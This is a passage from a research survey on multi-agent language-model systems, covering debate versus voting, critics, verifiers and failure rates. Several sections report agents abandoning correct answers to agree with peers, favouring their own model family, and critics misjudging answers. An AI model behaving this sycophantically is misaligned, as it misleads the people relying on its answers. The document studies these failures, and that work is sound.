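The team would do better if each agent handled more transactions before handing over. For long lists with these settings, the best number per agent is about √(2h / (λ × k)), or 4.5. If context length has no effect on reliability, λ is zero, handovers only make the result worse, and a team never beats one agent. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion under their assumption that agents use their context perfectly.

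Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b on 100 lists of each length, replacing the team's agent after every five transactions. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, team | Tokens written, one agent | Tokens written, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
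| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The comparison at 100 transactions is the most convincing, because both systems wrote about the same amount and the single agent read ten times as much. On the shorter lists, the team wrote far more than the single agent. The model used separate measurements of context overload and handover loss to predict that the team would start winning at 10 transactions. The shortest list had 20, so the experiment did not test the range where the model predicted that one agent would win.

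This gain may not require a second agent, because in the model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes is identical to a team with handovers.

Anchan and Sen also cite an audit in which GPT-5 scored 57.0% on a task with long price tables, and 96.5% after an expert divided the work among agents. They attribute the gain to shorter contexts, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists the same result as a case of unequal tools, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Teams have less to gain on tasks with short contexts. According to *MAS-Orchestra*, coordination often helped little even on hard competition mathematics.

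### More samples, more thinking or more agents?

A system can spend extra tokens on separate answers, on one longer line of reasoning, or on agents that read one another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the first and last of these by splitting a team's gain over a single answer into three parts:

team − one answer = (vote of K − one answer) + (larger vote − vote of K) + (team − larger vote)

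Each term is an accuracy, K is the number of agents, and the larger vote uses as many tokens as the team. Only the last part can count as a gain from coordination. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, two rounds of debate lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points compared with a vote over the five first answers, even though that vote used fewer tokens than the debate.

Whether extra samples are better than extra thinking depends on how often the samples fail together. In Anchan and Sen's simplest model, the error rate of a large vote can't fall below one sample's error rate multiplied by the correlation between samples. Suppose one sample fails 16.1% of the time and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, the vote's minimum error rate is 3.2%, so voting over many samples is better than one long line of reasoning. With a correlation of 0.8, the minimum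 is 12.9%, so longer thinking is better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. Teams beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included a stronger baseline, such as a vote, but in 53 of these they did not beat the stronger baseline. Against repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. The gap was 1.2 points when studies matched a specific resource, such as thinking tokens. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages may not represent the wider literature.

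A new experiment in the same paper used Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five agents debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. Within the margin of error, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better, so the result does not show that debate is worse.

The experiment included a placebo in which the agents read messages about other questions, and they still scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate. With this small model, the content of the messages seems to have contributed very little.

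A second test gave five agents a reason to communicate by splitting the evidence they needed to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. Debate chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 separate answers that used almost as many tokens, but guessing would have scored 25%. All five agents shared all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. When they read messages about other cases instead, they chose correctly 24.8% of the time, though they used 48% more tokens. Debate's lead over the vote therefore doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. A single call with all ten criteria scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used.

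### When do layers of agents help?

A model's context limits how many agents' messages it can read. One solution is a tree, in which each agent combines a few messages into one and passes it on. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, calculate when such a tree strengthens a weak signal and when it loses the signal.

Their theory covers yes-or-no questions and measures an agent's "bias", which is twice its accuracy minus one. Guessing has a bias of 0 and perfect accuracy has a bias of 1. When agents are only slightly better than guessing, each layer multiplies the bias by about

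α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × G)

Here γ is the share of the bias that survives a message, ρ is the correlation between agents' errors, and G is the gain from a majority vote of independent agents (1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five). The signal grows from layer to layer until it levels off if α is above 1, but the output of a deep tree approaches a random guess if α is 1 or less.

Suppose the agents are right 55% of the time, which is a bias of 0.1, and vote in groups of five. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, α is 1.61, and one layer raises accuracy to about 58%. With γ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, α is 0.86, and one layer lowers it to about 54.3%.

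Amplification alone is not enough, because the same budget could make one agent stronger. If a single agent's bias grows in proportion to its compute raised to the power β, the tree can overtake it only if

s = log α / log b > β

where b is the number of messages that each agent combines. In the favourable example, s = log 1.61 / log 5, or about 0.30. If β is 0.2, doubling a single agent's bias takes 32 times the compute, and a tree with a large enough budget can win before its accuracy levels off. If β is 0.4, doubling the bias takes less than six times the compute, and the single agent is the better investment.

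Liu and colleagues also prove that s can't exceed ½ in a tree of majority votes. This makes an ordinary vote hard to beat, since its bias grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers when those answers are weak and independent. A program can count those votes without putting them in any model's context, so the tree's main advantage, avoiding overfilling one agent's context, matters more for written arguments than for simple answers. Liu and colleagues checked their theory only in simulations that followed its assumptions, so they did not establish what values α or β take in real teams.

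The same theory covers a chain of agents that pass on one conclusion. If each message preserves 90% of the bias, five handovers reduce an accuracy of 70% to about 62%. A chain can improve only if its agents add new evidence or do useful work of their own.

### What can a critic add?

For a critic, the important question is whether it has information that the solver's context lacks. Let E be evidence from outside, such as the result of a search. Then

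I(Y; C, E) ≥ I(Y; C)

The left side is larger whenever E adds information about the answer beyond what C provides. A critique based on that evidence can therefore convey information that no message computed from C alone could. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each have a private reading of a machine's state from a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the machine has two equally likely states and the sensors err independently, a single reading is correct 70% of the time and the majority of the three is correct 78.4% of the time.

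A critic that only rereads the solver's context has no information that the solver lacks. It may still help by doing more computation or catching something the solver missed, but a solver that made perfect use of its context would not need that help. The solver might do equally well if it used the critic's tokens for its own work.

A software test can give the solver new information or only reveal what the context already implies. Suppose a user's test, which the solver has not seen, checks that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5. If the task description didn't say how to handle even-length lists, the expected value is new information. If the critic only runs code that is already in the context, an ideal reader could work out the output without running it. A real model often can't do so reliably, so running the code can still be very useful.

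If the critic can use a test or search tool, a fair comparison gives the solver the same tool. The data processing inequality then applies to the context and the new evidence together, so a separate critic no longer has more information than the solver.

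## How do shared critiques spread errors?

Voting over separate answers works because independent mistakes partly cancel out. But when agents read one another's answers and critiques, one agent's mistake can spread to the whole team. Agents may give up correct answers to agree with their peers. Models with similar training may make the same mistake, so none of them catches it. A false lesson may enter a memory that every later agent reads. A faulty agent may also mislead the rest.

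### Giving up right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents answer questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. They formed ten groups from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested each on three benchmarks. The vote after the debate was less accurate than the vote on the first answers in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. However, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them.

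This looks like conformity, but a peer's argument might also have persuaded the models. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested models without peer arguments. A model answered a question, read one-line answers from six invented peers, and answered again. In the "mixed" condition, three peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
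|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with the mixed condition, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of helpful ones by only 18.8. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already leads in the mixed condition, so moving to six wrong answers is a bigger change than moving to six right ones. The questions a model first got wrong are also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues note.

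The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen copied a unanimous group almost regardless of whether the group was right, while Gemma rarely changed its answer. Mistral changed 44.3% of its answers even when all six peers said they were unsure. This means that much of its revision was not conformity.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied real debates between larger models. They measured how often a team failed to agree on the right answer when its agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B failed on 86.4% of such questions after five rounds. The pair's overall accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for a single agent.

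Adding a judge cut the failure rate to 41.2%. Part of this drop is automatic, because a judge has to choose an answer, while two debaters can keep disagreeing, which counts as a failure. A judge choosing at random between one right answer and one wrong one would fail 50% of the time.

Yao and colleagues attribute these failures to sycophancy, or excessive agreement. They had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent echoed the others, and the scores correlated strongly (0.902) with how often agents abandoned correct answers. But they had told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, so the two measures partly count the same behaviour and the correlation is only weak evidence about the cause.

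Prompts have done little to fix the problem. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce harmful changes and often increased them. Yao and colleagues gave debaters personas on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". The best of 45 combinations raised the accuracy of two Qwen agents from 83.6% to 83.9%, still below the 85.5% of a single Qwen agent. The gain may be due to chance, because they chose the best combination using the same questions on which they measured its accuracy. Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect once more before their final answer, but this made them less willing to change any answer, right or wrong.

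### Does it matter who gave the answer?

In a typical debate prompt, labels tell each agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether these labels affect the outcome. They measured conformity, the share of disagreements in which an agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy, the share in which it keeps its own. They then extended the counting model from their earlier work on debate and voting, so that an answer can add more or less than one count depending on its label:

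conformity − obstinacy = (c_peer − c_own + w_peer − w_own) / (total counts after the update)

Here c_peer and c_own are the agent's existing counts for the two answers, and w_peer and w_own are the weights of the two labels. Suppose an agent has 3 counts for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. If both labels have weight 1, the counts become 4 and 3, and the agent keeps its answer 57% of the time. Raising only the peer's weight to 3 makes the counts 4 and 5, so the agent switches 56% of the time, even though the answers are the same.

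Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the labels by removing them and measuring the difference again. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched its answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept it in 19.2% with the labels, compared with 51.2% and 48.8% without them. The labels shifted agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, and towards their own answers in the other two.

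Hiding the labels is easy, but it also prevents some corrections. In the same test, the rate at which correct agents adopted a wrong peer's error fell by 64.3%, and the rate at which wrong agents adopted the right answer fell by 14.9%. When the agents are copies of one model, these two situations are equally common. Hiding the labels then raises accuracy if the original rate of harmful switches was at least about a quarter of the rate of helpful ones. That is very likely for a model that switched in 80% of disagreements.

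*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) confirms that labels affect a model's answer even when the text stays the same. Relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own changed the odds between the competing answers by a factor of about 2.1 in a Qwen model, 3.0 in a Llama model and 3.7 in a Gemma model.

Group labels also affect how often models adopt their peers' errors. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. The last rate fell to 4.2% when the groups were only colours, "blue" and "green". Trusting the other group less helped here only because its answers were always wrong.

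One dissenter with the right answer did not reliably help either. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from another, conformity rose to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step was more effective. It cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects, but made outputs longer. Qu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes when every peer was wrong, but not when some peers were right and others wrong.

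*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how such a preference can decide a group's answer. In one case, agents had to elect a leader while answering a difficult science question. One Qwen agent had the right answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had answered C, and gave their shared model family as the reason. A round later, two Qwen agents sent it the answer C, and it switched to C. The agent it had voted for won the election with seven of nine votes, and the group answered C.

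A designer who hides identities has to hide them in every channel. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that removing names from only one channel can make a system look unbiased, because biases in opposite directions cancel out in the measurement.

### When models make the same mistake

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens among the 71 models mentioned earlier and among 349 models tested on questions that mostly had ten options.

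| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models guessed at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | Not measured | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

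Among the 71 models, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and choose among the wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is wrong 2% of the time. Now suppose that when one errs, the other also errs 60% of the time, and that when both err, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong 9% of the time.

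A critic can miss errors that it also makes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same developer.

The overlap can be even greater in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

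Mixing models is the usual remedy, but the results are inconsistent. Yao and colleagues ran debates without a judge, in which two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.1% for three Qwen agents. A pair with one agent of each model scored 65.8%, compared with 66.6% for two Qwen agents. On CommonsenseQA, the mixed trio scored 0.3 points higher than the all-Qwen trio, while the mixed pair scored 2.6 points lower than the all-Qwen pair. The drawback of mixing is that a weaker model may replace a stronger one.

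### AI reviewers and AI adjudicators

In a December 2026 test described in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The eight models' combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

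Nine AI adjudicators then read either the AI reviews or the human ones and recommended whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had read human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejecting it after reading the human reviews.

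The comparison favours the human reviews, since the conferences had presumably based their decisions on them. A conference's decision can be wrong, and the main measure of omissions gave no credit for faults that only the AI reviewers found. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, because an AI review may be better than a typical human one and still omit the same points as other AI reviews. The adjudicators' unanimity is therefore weak evidence about whether the paper deserved acceptance.

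### False lessons in shared memory

A wrong lesson in a shared memory reaches every agent that later reads it, including agents that would not have made the mistake, whereas a wrong message in a debate usually disappears when the task ends. For example, the reflection based on a misreading of the function name `double_the_difference` misled one actor on one task. In a shared playbook, the same misreading could affect every task with a similar name.

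Voting can't reliably fix such a fault, because every voter has read the same rule. In the experiments on ACE's playbooks described earlier, rules such as "always supply an answer" raised the rate of unneeded answers from 37.5% to 69.0%. Suppose five agents work on each task, and each makes this mistake independently at these rates. A majority would then make the mistake on 27.5% of tasks without the rules and 82.3% with them, so voting lowers the error rate in the first case but raises it in the second. Real rates vary from task to task, but voting also makes errors more frequent wherever a false lesson makes the wrong action more likely than the right one.

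Pham and colleagues found two remedies, giving the reflector more detailed feedback and testing each playbook before use, but both require tasks with measurable outcomes. Some systems in *AgentStream* gave agents only the notes relevant to the current task. This should limit how far a false lesson spreads, though a relevant note can still be false.

### A faulty or misled member

An agent can harm a team without being malicious. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, some groups had one agent that used a much weaker model. The table shows how debate changed accuracy compared with a vote on the same group's first answers.

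| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |

Replacing one Llama agent with Mistral, the weakest model, roughly doubled the damage from debate. The two remaining Llama agents could have outvoted Mistral, but some of them apparently adopted its errors. Being open to other agents' answers can also help, as the last row shows. On two of the three benchmarks, a group with one strong member did better after discussion than before it.

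A wrong agent has more influence on the others when its messages carry an authority label. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used a separate classifier to score how strongly each answer endorsed a false claim, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.142 with no peers, 0.255 when all the peers were wrong, and 0.397 when the wrong peers' messages carried an authority label. When all the peers were right, the label made almost no difference (0.089 with it and 0.092 without). A team could therefore probably drop such labels with little harm, at least on questions of this kind.

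Qu and colleagues also varied authority by giving some peers titles such as "team leader". When more peers had titles, models moved more often towards the answer those peers supported, whether it was right or wrong. In teams that assign roles, a title such as "senior reviewer" may therefore give an agent more influence without making it more accurate.

In a pipeline, an agent can mislead the others because no other agent checks its work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. In another case, peer critique suppressed a correct minority view.

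### How often do checks fail?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. On a sample also labelled by experts, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched their labels.

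Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists the shares for all 14 kinds. They add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all recorded failures. These are the ones most relevant to critique:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
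| Withholding information | 0.85% |

Missing and incorrect verification together account for 17.3% of failures. The whole verification category, which also includes early stopping, accounts for 23.5%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 records, put the category at 21.3%.

These shares don't show how many failures better checks would prevent. A good final check could also catch errors listed under other headings, such as disobeying the task's instructions, which accounts for 11.8% of failures. The list also has no separate entry for agents that abandon a right answer to agree with their peers, so a low count for communication failures doesn't mean that conformity is rare. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the shares may differ with current models.

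Changing which agent has the final say can improve results. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, one agent sometimes ended the conversation without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4%.

A later taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of its failures have no equivalent in the earlier list, such as a team never discovering that one member has an ability the team needs. Others appear in both, such as an agent delegating work and then not using the result.

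## When can a critique loop guarantee a correct result?

If a critique loop releases an output only after a sound verifier accepts it, every released output meets the verifier's specification, meaning the conditions that the verifier checks. Bad critiques can waste attempts, but they don't weaken this guarantee. Suppose the task is to find a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051 itself, and the verifier divides 8,051 by each proposed factor and looks for a remainder. Even if a critic insists that 81 is a factor and every agent agrees, the verifier will find a remainder of 32 and reject it.

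### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only released outputs, and the system may never release one. A verifier that rejects everything is sound. Even with a perfect verifier, the loop finishes only if the agents eventually write something acceptable. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

chance of finishing within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. With p at 10%, the average is ten attempts, and 15 attempts are enough 79% of the time. With p at 0.1%, 15 attempts are enough only 1.5% of the time, and with p at zero the loop runs forever. Critiques matter here, because a good one raises p for the next attempt and a misleading one lowers it.

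A limit on attempts ensures that a critique loop stops, but it may stop without an answer. *ARCANA* (2026), a multi-agent system for grid puzzles, ends each task when it has a verified solution or has used up its computing budget. The critic in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) can accept a recommendation, send it back or escalate it to a person. If a recommendation still fails after the allowed number of revisions, the critic escalates it with a list of the failed checks and the information needed from an engineer. A system that instead released its latest draft when the budget ran out could no longer guarantee a correct result.

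The specification can also differ from what people want. A test suite that contains only lists of odd length can soundly verify that a function returns the right median on those lists. The faulty median function from earlier sections passes this suite, and that result is correct for the lists tested. A specification can also be too strict, like the exact-match rule that marked "women's interest magazines" wrong five times.

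### When the critic makes mistakes

Most critics are language models, which are not sound. How far to trust their approval depends on the candidates as well as the critic. Let c be the share of candidate answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = c × a / (c × a + (1 − c) × f)

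Suppose 10% of candidate answers are right, and the critic accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only half of the accepted answers are therefore right, although the critic judges 90% of all candidates correctly.

The table shows what happens when a second critic of the same quality must also approve.

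| Critics | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Two, with identical errors | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Copies of one model, or models with similar training, probably belong in one of the last two rows, because models often make the same mistakes.

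The same critic's approval is less reliable on harder problems. If only 1% of 1,000 candidates are right, it accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 8% of the time. Retrying raises the risk of releasing a wrong answer. On a problem that the team can't solve, every candidate is wrong, and the critic has a 10% chance of accepting each one. Over 15 attempts, the system has a 79% chance of releasing a wrong answer, whereas a sound verifier would reject all 15 candidates and the system would release no answer.

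Wrongly rejecting good work also does harm. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) studied searches in which a verifier chooses which partial solutions to continue. As the number of samples grew, these searches lost their advantage over plain repeated sampling and eventually did worse, because the verifier sometimes discarded every path to a right answer.

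### Self-critique compared with exact checks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared the two kinds of critic directly. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four types, all of which a short program can check exactly:

- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring.** Colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
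- **Blocksworld.** Plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order.
- **Mystery Blocksworld.** Solve the same planning problems with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

In one loop, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own answers. In another, a program checked the answers and reported either only that an answer was wrong or what its first error was. Both loops stopped after 15 rounds, and GPT-4's prompt included all its earlier attempts. A third arrangement gave GPT-4 no critique or history and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

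| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| No critique, up to 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| No critique, up to 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

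Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four problem types. GPT-4 often failed to recognise its own right answers, so the loop continued and usually ended on a worse one. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of valid colourings and 97.1% of valid Mystery Blocksworld plans.

On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the valid colourings and 6.5% of the invalid ones. If those rates also held in the loop, an approved first colouring would be right about 11% of the time, compared with 16% for an unchecked one. GPT-4's overall accuracy of 72.4% as a judge of colourings is misleading because most of the test colourings were invalid, and a critic that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%.

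The written critiques also contained errors. On graph colouring, GPT-4's critiques cited edges that didn't exist. On the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

Scores rose on all four types of problem when a program did the checking, and every failure was a problem that GPT-4 had not solved when the rounds ran out. An average value of p can be very misleading here. If GPT-4 had the same 40% chance on every Blocksworld problem, 15 fresh attempts would solve nearly all of them, but they solved 68%. On the Game of 24, the formula predicts 54%, but the result was 28%. GPT-4 evidently had almost no chance of solving some problems, and more attempts help little with those.

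Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the critiques matters little. Results on three of the four problem types support this. On those, naming the error worked about as well as reporting only that the answer was wrong, and 25 fresh attempts scored higher than either. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. The exception is Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty step raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts. A precise critique from a reliable source can therefore help a great deal, at least when the solver can use it.

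Models newer than GPT-4 still have trouble picking out their own right answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At least one answer was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement over a single answer that perfect choices would have given. For Gemini-3.5-flash, the figure was 43%.

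### Critics with tools

A tool can give a critic evidence that the model lacks. An early example is the system that Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built around a search engine and a Python interpreter. It works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The model checks the answer by calling a tool. For a factual question, it writes search queries and reads a short extract from the top page.
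3. The model writes a critique that includes what the tool returned.
4. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the model revises the answer and checks again, up to three times.

The table gives ChatGPT's results on 500 questions from each of three sets, scored by exact match with a known answer. "Search while answering" is ReAct, an earlier method that used the same search tool without a separate critique.

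| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with written reasoning | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Vote over ten answers | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| Critique without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Search while answering | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |
| Critique with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |

Search made the critiques much more useful on AmbigNQ and HotPotQA, but on TriviaQA a plain vote did just as well. Most of the gain on HotPotQA seems to come from the search itself, since searching while answering scored almost as high.

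The interpreter added little to the critique. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's programs gave the right answer 72.5% of the time before critique, 77.0% after critique without the interpreter and 78.2% with it. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, critique lowered an older model's score from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the interpreter. An interpreter runs a program reliably, but it can't detect that the program subtracts two numbers that the word problem says to add.

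CRITIC gets evidence from an external tool, but it is not a sound verifier because the model chooses what to look up and decides whether the evidence supports the answer.

### Examples and tests as the specification

A program can check a proposed solution when the task comes with examples. In ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids on average. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between two kinds of agent, both running on DeepSeek V3.2. Five explorers study the examples and describe possible rules. Five programmers read the descriptions, and each writes a rule as a Python function. The harness runs each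 function on the examples and compares its output with the expected grids cell by cell.

In a second version, a programmer whose function fails can also send out two new explorers, with notes on which ideas have already failed. These are the results on 400 public tasks:

| System | Guesses allowed | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One call with written reasoning | 1 | 30.0% | $0.004 |
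| Explorers and programmers | 2 | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with new exploration after failures | 2 | 67.3% | $0.62 |

In the first version, a programmer whose function matched at least half of the examples could see the failures and revise once. This added only 0.75 points, within the margin of error. Sending out new explorers looks more valuable than revision. The second version solved 45 tasks that the first did not, and on 31 of them the winning programmer had sent out new explorers. Moghe and Chin did not test the second version without this feature, so some of the gain may have come from its longer loop.

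Checking a rule against the examples reliably shows whether it fits them, but a rule can fit every example and still be wrong. In one task, the solver has to draw a border whose intended thickness depends on the innermost shape. The thickness is the side length for a square and the shorter side minus one for a rectangle. An incorrect rule that also fits the examples uses the larger of the gap between two regions and the difference between their colour numbers, and treats single cells as a special case.

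| Innermost shape | Intended rule | Other rule | Correct thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: 4 × 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Example 2: 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Example 3: 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Example 4: 3 × 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Example 5: 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test: 4 × 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In the first version, all five programmers chose the unintended rule and passed every example, so neither the check nor their agreement revealed the mistake. In the second version, four programmers chose that rule, while the fifth sent out new explorers and found the intended one. All five functions passed every example. The harness treats functions that predict the same test grid as one candidate, so it submitted one guess for each rule and solved the task, which it would have failed with a single guess.

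Software tests have the same limitation, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input they don't cover, as some of Reflexion's programs did.

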